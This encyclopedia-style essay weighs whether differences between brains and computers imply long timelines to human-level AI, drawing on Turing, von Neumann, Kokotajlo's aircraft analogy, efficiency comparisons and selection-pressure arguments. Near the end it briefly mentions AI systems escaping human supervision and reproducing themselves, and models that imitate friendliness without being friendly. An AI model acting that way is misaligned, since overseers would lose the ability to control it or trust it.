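# Whether the differences between brains and computers make human-level machine intelligence slow to achieve

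## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence differ by decades. One argument for the later dates is that brains and computers differ so deeply in their origins, design and materials that machines will not match human thought for decades, or even lifetimes. A forecast of when AI will reach a given level is called a timeline, and it is usually a probability distribution. The level is usually human-level machine intelligence, which means machines that perform about as well as people across most intellectual work, however they do it.

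A compact version of the argument appears in a 2008 reader comment on *A Premature Word on AI*, a blog post published on 31 May that year by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks. Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Roger Schank, who both expected slow progress towards general AI. He replied that ignorance of how to build such a machine does not justify a confident forecast of a long wait, and should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. The reader disagreed, granting that AI should be possible in principle but asking what reason anyone had to expect it on a time frame worth discussing, and listed five differences between brains and machines.

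Three of the differences concern how brains and machines come into being. First, brains developed because natural selection preserves whatever helps genes leave copies of themselves, while people build machines for their own goals. Second, evolution has no foresight and takes very long periods to patch together what already exists, while engineers can reflect on a design and work quickly. Third, evolution combines improvements through sex, which shuffles the genes of two parents in their offspring, while engineers share information with each other.

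The remaining two differences concern the finished brain and computer. Brains consist of neurons, which the reader described as messy bags of fluid with analog behaviour, meaning that their signals vary by degrees. Computers consist of digital logic circuits, whose signals are read only as 0 or 1. Most computers are also organised more simply than brains. They follow the von Neumann architecture, in which a single memory holds both the program and the data, and a separate processor fetches instructions from it and carries them out one after another.

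The reader asked why anyone should think that people could replicate "within a few lifetimes" what evolution produced over millions of years, using something entirely different from the original. The reader ended the comment by saying that nobody yet understood even the brain of the nematode, a tiny worm.

### Neurons, chips and neural networks

A neuron is a cell that signals by voltage. Its membrane separates electrically charged atoms, which creates a voltage across it. Inputs from other cells raise or lower this voltage, and when it passes a threshold the neuron fires a brief pulse. The pulse runs along the cell's fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it causes packets of chemical transmitter to release their contents, which shift the voltage of the next cell. The packets are 30 to 50 nanometres across, according to teaching slides from UC San Diego (2020). A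 neuron is therefore only partly analog, because its voltage varies by degrees but the pulse either occurs or does not. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 synaptic connections each, which comes to around 600 trillion synapses.

A digital chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, which are electrical switches. A few transistors form a logic gate. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Enough gates in the right arrangement can add and multiply. The circuit treats every voltage within one band as 0 and every voltage within another band as 1, so small disturbances don't change the answer. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number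 of these operations per second, so a chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nerve tissue and silicon are both substrates, which are physical materials that carry out computation.

The term "neural network" invites confusion, because in AI it refers to a program, and the program normally runs on digital chips. The idea did come from the study of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a mathematical model in which each neuron is a logic device that either turns on or does not, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the foundations of AI to that model. A modern network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs *x* by connection strengths *w*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve *f*:

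output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where *b* is one more adjustable number. Stone points out how much this leaves out. A typical artificial unit has no memory of what reached it a moment ago, whereas both the voltage of a biological neuron and its rate of firing depend on its recent inputs.

Training sets the connection strengths, and the standard method is gradient descent. The computer measures the error in the network's output, works out whether a slightly higher or lower strength for each connection would reduce it, and changes each strength slightly in that direction. In symbols, each strength *w* becomes *w* − *η* × (∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error and *η* sets the size of the step.

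Suppose a single connection has strength 1, the input is 2 and the desired output is 6. Leaving out the curve and the extra number *b*, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to the strength is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the strength rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the strength close to 3, which gives the desired output. Training a large network repeats this for billions of connections at once, using an algorithm called back-propagation to compute the slopes efficiently. Stone notes that most researchers think back-propagation is an implausible description of how brains learn. The first and largest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict human text.

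The contrast between neurons and digital logic leaves out software. The chips that run a present-day AI system are very different from nerve tissue, but the program running on them derives loosely from a theory of the brain, which it greatly simplifies.

### The missing premise

Set out as steps, the reader's argument looks like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, and needed millions of years to do it.
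2. People who build AI want to replicate that result.
3. Their motives, their way of designing, their way of combining improvements, their components and their overall layouts all differ from those behind the brain.
4. *(Unstated)* Building something by different means takes about as long as evolution took, or longer.
5. So there is no good reason to expect human-level machine intelligence within a few lifetimes.

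The comment does not include the claim about how long different means take, but its conclusion does not follow without a similar claim. Even if evolution was slow and engineers work differently, success could take ten years or ten thousand.

The argument could rest on a weaker premise. Suppose that "a few lifetimes" means three lives of eighty years, or 240 years, and that evolution needed one million years, which is less than the reader allowed. Engineers would then have to work about 4,000 times as fast as evolution to finish in time. If evolution needed a hundred million years, the factor would be about 400,000. The argument therefore works only if deliberate design falls short of a speed-up of that order, and perhaps it does. But a list of differences cannot show this, because a difference from a slow process may be a reason for speed. The reader's own list includes one that seems to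 be such a reason, which is that designers can reflect on what they are doing.

The two differences in the finished object support the missing premise in another way. If the job is to reproduce the brain's workings in a material and layout unsuited to them, the mismatch might well make the work slow, however fast the engineers work. How strong this support is depends on whether human-level machine intelligence requires reproducing the brain's workings.

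A more modest reading of the comment may be fairer. The reader asked what reason there is to expect AI soon, and someone who asks that need not believe that different methods are slow, only that nobody has shown them to be fast. This version is much harder to refute, but it also supports much less. If nobody has good grounds for an early date, it doesn't follow that anybody has good grounds for a late one. The result is a very wide forecast, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had recommended in the post. To reach a long timeline, the reader still needs the premise about time.

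### Three conclusions and two targets

People who point to the differences between brains and computers draw stronger or weaker conclusions from them. Some hold that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. The reader of 2008 rejected that and held only that a few lifetimes may not be enough to achieve it. A still milder conclusion is that it will not arrive for decades. Stone ends with a similar view, suggesting that a general-purpose machine may stay about ten years in the future "for many decades to come".

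These claims need different support. Showing that something is impossible requires identifying an obstacle that no amount of time or effort would remove. A claim about lifetimes or decades requires an estimate of the rate of progress, and for decades the estimate must be fairly precise, since an error of a factor of three turns twenty years into sixty. One claim can also be false while another is true. If human-level machines arrive in the late 2030s, a 2008 prediction of "not for decades" will have been right, but "not for a few lifetimes" will have been wrong. Proof that such machines are possible would not show whether either claim about time is true.

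A second and more damaging ambiguity is whether the machines are supposed to achieve human-like cognition, which means thinking the way humans do, or human-level performance, which requires only results as good as people's. Stone makes nearly this distinction when he divides AI researchers into scientists, who want a system that thinks like a human, and technologists, who want a system that solves a difficult problem and do not mind how. Yet in the same passage he defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to tackle a wide range of tasks, and then restates this as an AI that could think like a human. These definitions are not equivalent, because a machine might tackle a wide range of tasks without thinking like a human.

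The board game Go shows that a program can match human performance without playing the way humans do. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then from many games against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Stone recounts that one of AlphaGo's moves in the match was so strange that the experts watching first took it for a serious mistake. If someone had applied the argument to Go in 2008, they would have said that no program would match the best players for lifetimes, because human players rely on an evolved brain of living neurons and computers have nothing of the kind. That prediction would have failed within eight years as a claim about winning, though it would have held up well as a claim about playing the way humans play, since the program's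 strategies did differ from human ones.

Go is a narrow case, though. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself as often as its owners can pay for. Most intellectual work has none of these features. A defender of the argument can therefore reply that a machine can match people at a single task without thinking as they do, but that a machine that could do nearly everything people do would have to think much like them. This is a serious reply, and if it is correct, the differences between brains and computers do affect performance. But it is a further claim about intelligence and needs its own evidence. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and part of the dispute is whether a machine could likewise do what people do without working as a brain does.

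### Von Neumann and Turing

The engineering half of the comparison goes back to the first electronic computers. McCulloch compared nerve cells with the vacuum tubes of early machines and found that the cells were about a thousandth as fast, but were far smaller and used far less energy. Von Neumann took up the subject in lectures he wrote for Yale University but was too ill to deliver. He was still working on the manuscript when he died in February 1957, according to History of Information. Yale published it, unfinished, in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*. The first part describes the computer, and the second compares the brain with it, system by system.

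Von Neumann thought that a nervous system could carry out the basic operations of arithmetic and logic, and so had the full power of a general-purpose computer. But he thought it could not have the same layout as the machines he had helped to design. His reason, according to *Von Neumann on the brain (2015)*, was that a machine that did one thing at a time with parts as slow as neurons would need an immense time for what brains do routinely, so the brain must do very many things at once. He judged the brain to be partly digital and partly analog, and believed it used a statistical code, in which the frequency of pulses carries the message, instead of the exact digits of a computer. Two of the five contrasts drawn in 2008 already appear in his account, in more careful form, but he used them to describe two ways of computing and did not derive a date for human-level machine intelligence from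 them.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answers a stronger objection, that the differences make machine thought impossible rather than slow to achieve. According to this objection, the nervous system is continuous, and a small error about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one. A digital computer moves between separate states and therefore cannot mimic a nervous system. Turing accepted the difference but denied that it mattered for his test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He gave the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but if asked for the value of π, it could pick at random among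 values close to 3.14, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This reply works because Turing's test judges performance, and it would not answer someone who wanted the computer to reproduce the analyser's inner process.

Turing also saw no theoretical importance in the fact that nervous systems and modern computers both use electricity. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computer did not use it, and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. If this similarity proves so little, differences in what brains and computers are made of may also prove little.

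None of this yields a date, and Turing's own prediction was wrong. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. No program came near that in 2000. But he also addressed the premise that the reader of 2008 left unstated, nearly six decades before that reader wrote. Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He hoped this search would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation to fix it.

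## Whether difference from the brain is evidence of delay

The reader of 2008 inferred a long wait from a list of differences without explaining how the differences would cause delay. Many later arguments do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo described their common pattern in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021): the brain has some property X that seems important to how it works, nobody knows how to give X to an AI system, and evolution took a long time to produce X, so powerful AI is not near. X could be the brain's low energy use, its ability to reassign tasks after an injury, or its complexity.

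Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks that lists of such properties are almost no evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. If a simple neural network with ten times the size and training of a human brain were enough for powerful AI, such AI might be only years away. He argues that the human brain would look exactly as it does now even in that case, because evolution would have had the same reasons to make it intricate. If so, nobody can tell from the brain's intricacy whether a simple network would be enough.

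### Why evolution would make brains intricate anyway

Kokotajlo gives five reasons. The simplest is that evolved things usually baffle people, even where a simple design would do the same job. Up to the time of the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon without flapping their wings, but few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. He notes that there is still no comprehensive theory of flapping flight, although aeroplanes have flown for more than a century.

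Two more reasons concern limits on animals that computers largely escape. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even harder, so evolution tends to fit the same ability into a smaller brain with specialised parts. Animals also have limited time to learn. One that needed a childhood ten times as long would be far more likely to die before it bred, so evolution builds in instincts instead. A company that wants a bigger network or a longer training run has to pay for chips and electricity, which is a real limit but a much looser one.

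Refining the brain's layout also requires very little extra from evolution, which already runs through millions of individuals over millions of generations and tests variations in the layout along with other traits. Finally, an animal whose brain had no inborn tendencies might be highly capable but leave no descendants, because nothing would direct it towards food, safety or mates. Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's complexity may serve to give people goals that help their genes spread, and add little to their abilities.

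The reasons about size and childhood are the most convincing, because these constrain animals more than they constrain engineers. The last reason is a conjecture. The point about how easily evolution adds refinements could also support the case for delay, because if intelligence depended on many refinements, engineers would have to find them without evolution's enormous number of trials. The five reasons show only that the brain would probably be intricate whether or not intelligence required it, not that a simple network would be enough.

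### How far the brain's intricacy should move a forecast

Probability theory offers a precise way to state the claim. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is on two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | AI is far off) / P(evidence | AI is near)

A forecaster multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. If she thinks AI is equally likely to be near or far off, her odds are 1 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, so her probability that AI is far off goes from 50 to 80 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves it at 50 per cent, however striking the evidence is. If an intricate brain is equally probable on both hypotheses, learning that the brain is intricate should not change her forecast.

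A ratio of exactly 1 is probably a little too low. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of finding a simple, easily understood brain is 5 per cent if AI is near and 1 per cent if it is far off. The chances of finding an intricate brain are then 95 and 99 per cent, a ratio of about 1.04, which raises the forecaster's probability of a long wait from 50 to 51 per cent. A simple brain would have cut that probability to about 17 per cent. An intricate brain is only slight evidence of a long wait, because she should have expected to find one whether AI was near or far off. This is close to what Kokotajlo claims, since he writes "almost zero" and not "zero".

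None of the five reasons bears on the other half of the pattern, that nobody knows how to build X, because that is a claim about the state of engineering. Kokotajlo answers that even just before engineers succeed, there will be many properties they cannot reproduce, as there were with birds in 1900. That seems right, so a forecaster can learn little from the mere existence of such properties. But she could learn a good deal from how quickly the list of them has shortened, because that measures progress.

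### Two conditions that repair the argument

Kokotajlo does not think that every argument of this kind must fail. An argument from property X needs to establish that:

1. AI of the kind in question requires X.
2. Engineers will not find X fairly soon after they have the other main ingredients, which he takes to be a large enough network and enough training.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the target. Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society, and he counts sufficiently strong research tools as an example even if they are worse than people at other tasks. A property could be necessary for human-level machine intelligence but not for transformative AI. If the target is human-like cognition, almost any property of human thought is necessary. Arguments that switch between these targets can therefore seem stronger than they are.

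For the second condition, Kokotajlo lists several ways engineers might acquire X quickly. They can run an automated search, as evolution did but far more efficiently. They can borrow ideas from biology or think of their own. Or they can increase the other ingredients until the design problem becomes easier. With more power to spare, he argues, a larger range of designs will work, so engineers need less insight to find one. He does not claim that enlarging a failed design will make it work, since Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

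Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance that human-level machine intelligence requires X and a 0.4 chance that, if it does, engineers will still need decades to produce X once the other ingredients are in place. The chance that X causes a delay of decades is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A forecaster who chooses 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72 and has a strong case for a long timeline. These numbers are invented, but assigning them shows what an argument has left out. The reader of 2008 gave no support for either probability.

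People who make this argument usually mention several properties at once. If five properties each had a 0.12 chance of causing a delay, independently of each other, the chance that at least one causes a delay would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 0.47. Adding the five probabilities would give 0.6, which is too high because addition counts more than once the cases in which two or more properties would each cause a delay. With ten properties, the sum would be 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

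The five properties are unlikely to be independent, because they all belong to the same organ. If a large, simple network is enough, none of them is necessary. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance of this, and a 0.3 chance that AI needs all five, each with an independent 0.4 chance of taking decades to reproduce. Each property still has a 0.12 chance of causing a delay, but the chance that at least one does is now 0.3 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 0.28. Adding more properties to the list could not raise the total above 0.3. But 0.28 is more than twice 0.12, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss the properties one by one because each is unlikely to cause a delay.

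Kokotajlo suggested repairing the argument by basing it on data efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. He sketched a case for both conditions and called it a good argument, but said he was not yet convinced.

### Engines and bird muscle

The two conditions do not establish how often a difference from nature causes delay. Kokotajlo's evidence on this comes from the invention of the aeroplane. He imagines two forecasters in the late nineteenth century. One expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power per kilogram. The other points out that engineers have failed to reproduce or explain the way birds flap, soar for long distances without flapping, and steer through gusts without crashing. Evolution needed billions of generations to achieve this, so the second forecaster sees no reason to expect quick success.

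The first forecaster would have done well, because the power-to-weight ratio of engines rose over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the date of the first flights. Kokotajlo began the essay with a hunch that this ratio was the key quantity, confirmed halfway through that the Wrights' motor came close to bird muscle, and then paid an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. Kokotajlo concludes that the decade in which someone would invent the aeroplane depended on engines, although insight and experiment determined who that was.

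Kokotajlo admits to several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the power-to-weight ratios of the engines alone should be higher, perhaps about double. The value for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that any of this changes the overall picture, and he may be right, since a twofold error would matter little on a graph that covers such a wide range. But he offers no argument in the essay that size and training time are to neural networks what power and weight were to aircraft.

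A light, powerful engine was not enough for flight, as the failure of the Wrights' rival Samuel Langley shows. Langley was the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution. His engine, which his assistant Charles Manly had rebuilt, weighed 1.5 kilograms per kilowatt, which Google Arts & Culture describes as the best ratio of any engine in the world until 1906. The Wrights' engine gave 12 horsepower and weighed 77 kilograms, or about 8.6 kilograms per kilowatt. Manly's was delivering 40 horsepower as early as April 1902, according to *Note 28*, a technical note on a website about racing engines. Langley's aircraft still crashed twice in 1903 because its structure was too weak. According to Monash University's account of his career, he spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses the machine would bear. His last attempt failed on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

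If the Wrights' motor was about as good as bird muscle, Langley had one several times better about twenty months before anybody flew. So in this case, a large surplus of power did not make up for poor design. But the two teams worked in the same few years, which fits Kokotajlo's more limited claim about the decade.

Kokotajlo's illustration of the value of surplus power also contained an error. He described a U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and said its low centre of gravity would keep it upright, but later conceded that a low centre of gravity does not help. Some experimenters before the Wrights had relied on the same idea, and their machines swung like pendulums. Kokotajlo wrote that the embarrassment made him take somewhat more seriously the possibility that AI still lacks important insights.

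The Wrights themselves saw skill as a bigger problem than engines. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to a leading authority on flight, Wilbur Wright (1900) wrote that "what is chiefly needed is skill rather than machinery". A soaring buzzard convinced him that flight required knowledge and skill but that motors were partly unnecessary. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and Wilbur thought nobody could learn to balance an aircraft with so little practice. His view shows that people close to the work would have named a different key quantity than Kokotajlo does. It does not refute Kokotajlo's view, because inventors can focus on a problem and still solve it within a few years.

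The flight case is also limited as evidence because it is one example, and Kokotajlo chose it knowing how it ended. His hunch about engines deserves some credit because it came before he had the data, but he already knew that people had built flying machines and roughly when. A forecaster in 1880 would have had to pick the engine from a list of problems that included wing shape, structure and control, without knowing whether any of them would be solved.

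Flight is also a much easier goal to define than intelligence. Anyone watching could see whether the machine had left the ground, and mechanics relates an engine's power to the weight it can keep in the air. Nobody has a comparable test for human-level intelligence across most kinds of work, or a theory for calculating how large a network it needs. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence. He would like to see a study of many inventions with obvious counterparts in nature, and thinks it would provide strong evidence for short timelines if it showed that flight was typical.

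### Other machines with living counterparts

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, announced a project of roughly this kind in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), which describes the project as in progress and without results. The group did complete one part, on the energy efficiency of flight. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines by the distance covered per unit of energy, and by that distance multiplied by the flyer's weight. The second measure avoids penalising a machine merely for being large.

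Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made rough estimates for a wider range of devices. The first two rows below come from AI Impacts and the rest from Christiano.

| Engineered | Evolved | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747-400 | Wandering albatross | Mass × distance per unit of energy | Albatross 2 to 8 times better |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aircraft | Monarch butterfly | Distance per unit of energy | Butterfly 3,000 to 20,000 times better |
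| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy for the same work | Kidney 100 to 1,000 times better |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy for the same work | Heart 10 to 100 times better |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for a given power | Eye 1,000 to 10,000 times better |
| V100, a graphics chip now several generations old | Brain | Computation per unit of energy | Brain 10 to 100 times better |
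| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | Panel somewhat better |
| Solar panel | Fast-growing water plant | Time to recover the energy spent on building it | Plant about 10,000 times better |

Christiano's overall impression was that a human-made artefact typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance, and that manufacturing adds a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times. He had expected the gaps to be larger and less regular. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, forecasts that start from the brain later used estimates like his as correction factors of about 10 to 1,000.

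A later figure seems to reverse the result for flight by a wide margin, but the margin comes from the method of calculation. In October 2022, AI Impacts (2020) added the Airbus Zephyr S, a light solar-powered drone, to its table and concluded that engineers beat evolution on mass times distance per joule by two orders of magnitude. The drone scored 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule, against at most 3 for the albatross. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), published by AI Impacts, calculates this score from the distance flown in 26 days and the energy in a single full battery, although the drone's solar panels kept supplying more energy during the flight. If the battery had emptied and refilled once a day, the score would be about 4.3, and any sunlight that powered the motors directly would lower it further. The drone may therefore be about as efficient as an albatross.

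These figures show that nature is usually more efficient, but they don't by themselves support the argument from difference. None of them measures how long an invention took, and the devices were useful long before their efficiency came close to nature's. The Wright Flyer scored about 0.042 kilogram-metres per joule on AI Impacts' central estimate, and the albatross about 2.2, so the first aeroplane flew despite being some fifty times less efficient than the bird. Efficiency mattered a great deal to birds, since one as wasteful as the Flyer would probably starve, but engineers could not reproduce the bird's efficiency and flight did not require it. Efficiency would therefore have failed Kokotajlo's first condition.

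However, the sample leaves out failures, because a machine enters the table only if somebody has built one that does roughly the same job as its biological counterpart. Christiano mentions that nobody understands many of the liver's functions well enough to replicate them, and he worries that this might be true of the hardest things biology does. He also notes that for many organs a hundredfold loss of efficiency would make a replacement useless, so hardly anyone tries to build one. If intelligence is more like the liver than the kidney, comparisons with successful machines will make it look easier to replicate than it is.

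### Resemblance to the brain and the lesson of the wing

The same caution applies to arguments from similarity to the brain. In "Failure By Analogy" (November 2008), Yudkowsky attacked the reasoning that a neural network should be able to think because it is built like a brain. An alchemist who coats lead with yellow lemon glaze makes it resemble gold in color, but it is still lead. To infer that a network will think because it resembles a brain, someone would have to know that the resemblance includes whatever makes brains think.

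Yudkowsky doubted that a neural network's resemblance to the brain was a reason to expect it to be intelligent. He pointed out that an earthworm's brain is also made of neurons, so a network might just as well resemble that. Perhaps the abilities of human brains come almost entirely from the long selection that shaped their design, and neurons might simply be the material evolution had to work with.

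He made the same complaint about people who count the signals that pass between neurons each second, build a computer that performs as many operations, and expect intelligence to emerge. Without pointing to the brain, they could not explain why 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second should be the right amount, or why computing power should produce intelligence at all. The complaint also applies to Kokotajlo's optimistic forecaster, who takes the size of the brain as a target. That forecaster can cite flight as one precedent, but this is also an argument by analogy.

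In the same essay, Yudkowsky compared the likeness between neural networks and biology to that between a voodoo doll and its victim. Networks trained by gradient descent later became the basis of the leading AI systems, which counts against his comparison. He was still right that likeness to the brain doesn't prove a network will work, since it was measured performance that showed these networks did. But the likeness had led researchers to try them in the first place, so an analogy can be a good source of guesses even when it proves nothing.

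Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers in support of his case and was fairly sure that they did not mention birds in their calculations. Others think the aeroplane succeeded because it copied the right feature of birds. Airships had already flown for about fifty years without copying birds at all. The aeroplane's designers copied the wing, which is shaped to produce lift as it moves through the air, but not the feathers or the flapping. On this view, networks of connected units are to intelligence what wings are to flight, and the many differences between artificial and biological neurons matter no more than an aeroplane's lack of feathers.

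The Wrights gave mixed accounts of what they learned from birds. Orville Wright's *How We Made the First Flight* says that a book on ornithology aroused the brothers' interest in the spring of 1899, and that they saw nothing in a bird's ability to fly that people could not build on a larger scale. In 1900, Wilbur Wright told Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings in opposite directions, and that he would use the same principle in his glider. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Orville later could think of nothing original that they had learned from birds. He compared learning from them to learning magic from a magician, whose movements make sense only to someone who already knows the trick. Wilbur's letter is better evidence of what they thought at the time, because he wrote it before they had succeeded. Even so, he could not learn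 how to build a machine that twisted its wings just by watching a buzzard do it.

If the aeroplane did copy something essential, then a few differences from birds mattered a great deal and most did not matter at all. A list of those differences drawn up in 1890 could not have shown which ones mattered. Someone who expects long timelines can therefore accept the history of flight and still hold that AI lacks its equivalent of the wing, or of the twist that keeps the wing level. They would then have to identify the missing part and give a reason to expect that finding it will take decades. The Wrights went from reading a book about birds to powered flight in less than five years, though others had worked on the problem for much longer.

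## Natural selection and human goals as driving forces

Someone who thinks AI lacks something as essential as the wing is to flight might say the missing part is the struggle to survive. The first difference on the 2008 reader's list, between natural selection and human goals, suggests this view. If minds become intelligent because they face pressure to survive and breed, machines that never face it may lag behind however good their engineers are.

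### What each process rewards

Natural selection has no goals. It favors a trait only in the sense that animals with the trait leave more surviving offspring, so the genes behind it become more common. Intelligence spreads only where it leads to more offspring than it prevents, and large brains place heavy demands on animals. Most living things, including all plants and bacteria, have no brain.

The people who train language models reward things other than survival. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, lists three in *The space of minds* (2025). Most of the training signal comes from predicting human text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, rewards the model for completing tasks, such as solving a maths problem. Companies also test different versions on large numbers of users and keep the one that gets more daily use. Animals, by contrast, must keep a body alive in a dangerous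 world full of allies and rivals, and Karpathy traces fear, anger, curiosity and the drive for status to that pressure.

### How a reward becomes a lasting change

Suppose a gene variant makes an ape slightly better at remembering which neighbours return favours, and carriers leave 1 per cent more surviving offspring as a result. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then rises by 1 per cent each generation. If chance plays no part, the variant takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the apes to 99 per cent.

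Only genes carry the changes from natural selection forward. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope points out that most of what animals learn during their lives is lost when their generation dies. The genome, from which a whole brain has to grow, is also small. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the human genome at about 750 megabytes in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

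Training a network to predict text changes its connections. Suppose a training text continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat", and the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.10. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.10, or 2.30. A step of gradient descent then adjusts the connections to make "mat" slightly more probable. If the probability rises to 0.11, the error falls to 2.21. Training then continues on the next piece of text with the adjusted connections.

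In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to solve a problem without being shown how. It might write eight solutions to a maths problem, and a separate program checks the answers. If two are right and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. The right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. A common method makes every step of the right solutions more probable and every step of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences.

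Tests on users are closer to natural selection, because they are used to choose between whole versions and do not indicate which connection to change. But people decide what the tests measure, and can change it later. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on AI and natural selection, argues that because of this kind of planning, even a ruthless market may not favour selfish AI systems. This argument would no longer hold if such systems escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves.

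### Deery's argument from survival needs

The philosopher Oisin Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that survival needs are the proper measure of an evolved species' intelligence and also mostly shape it. Evolution does not shape artificial systems, so their designers would have to provide an equivalent, either by writing it explicitly into the system or by finding a way to replicate it. Deery thinks it is unclear how to do either. He applies this argument to hand-written rules, to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and to combinations of the two. He concludes that people cannot currently develop systems that are intelligent "in anything like the way" that members of an evolved species are.

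The conclusion is stronger than this reasoning supports. Not knowing how to provide an equivalent doesn't make it impossible, and someone might find a method by accident. The word "currently" also leaves the date open, so the argument could be right about 2020 but not apply to 2040.

Karpathy uses the difference in pressure to explain why language models are so uneven. They may do hard things well and then fail to count the letter r in "strawberry". He argues that animals face many tasks at once, some set by rivals, and that failing at any of them can mean death. A model that miscounts letters does not die, so nothing forces it to be competent at everything. He considers the difference in pressure more important than the differences in material and learning method, because it determines what each process produces in the long run.

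This difference explains why machines' abilities are uneven better than it explains why human-level intelligence would be slow to achieve. It also makes animals sound more general than they are. Our ancestors' survival never depended on long division, and people are still bad at it. Animals are competent at the range of tasks their ancestors faced, and a company can likewise make a model's abilities more even by training it on more tasks. However, people have to think of those tasks and prepare them, whereas animals faced theirs in nature without anyone's help.

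### Direct rewards and human text

Designers can reward the specific skill they want, which natural selection could not do. Proving theorems almost certainly did not help our ancestors survive, so human mathematical skill must be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. A trainer can give a machine millions of maths problems and reward the right answers. The robotics company Physical Intelligence observes in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that language models now solve problems at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

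Direct reward requires a quick and accurate way to tell good work from bad. Mathematics often has one, and so does programming, where a computer can test code by running it, but law does not. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that AI may never reason about law as well as it plays chess, because it can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which were good. A shortage of reliable rewards could therefore slow progress in much intellectual work, whether or not survival needs matter to intelligence.

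A second reply to Deery is that machines don't start from nothing, because people with evolved fears, loyalties and curiosity wrote the text on which language models train. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay of October 2025 that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy wrote that "pretraining is our crappy evolution". A network with billions of adjustable connections needs a great deal of information before it can do anything useful, and the internet is a rough substitute for evolution in supplying it. *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes his suggestion that such systems may be to animals what planes are to birds.

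Learning from text seems to avoid Deery's choice between writing in the effects of evolution and replicating them, because a network can pick up some of those effects from what people have written. How much it picks up is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. If they are right, a network may learn many human abilities from text but few of the motives that went with them.

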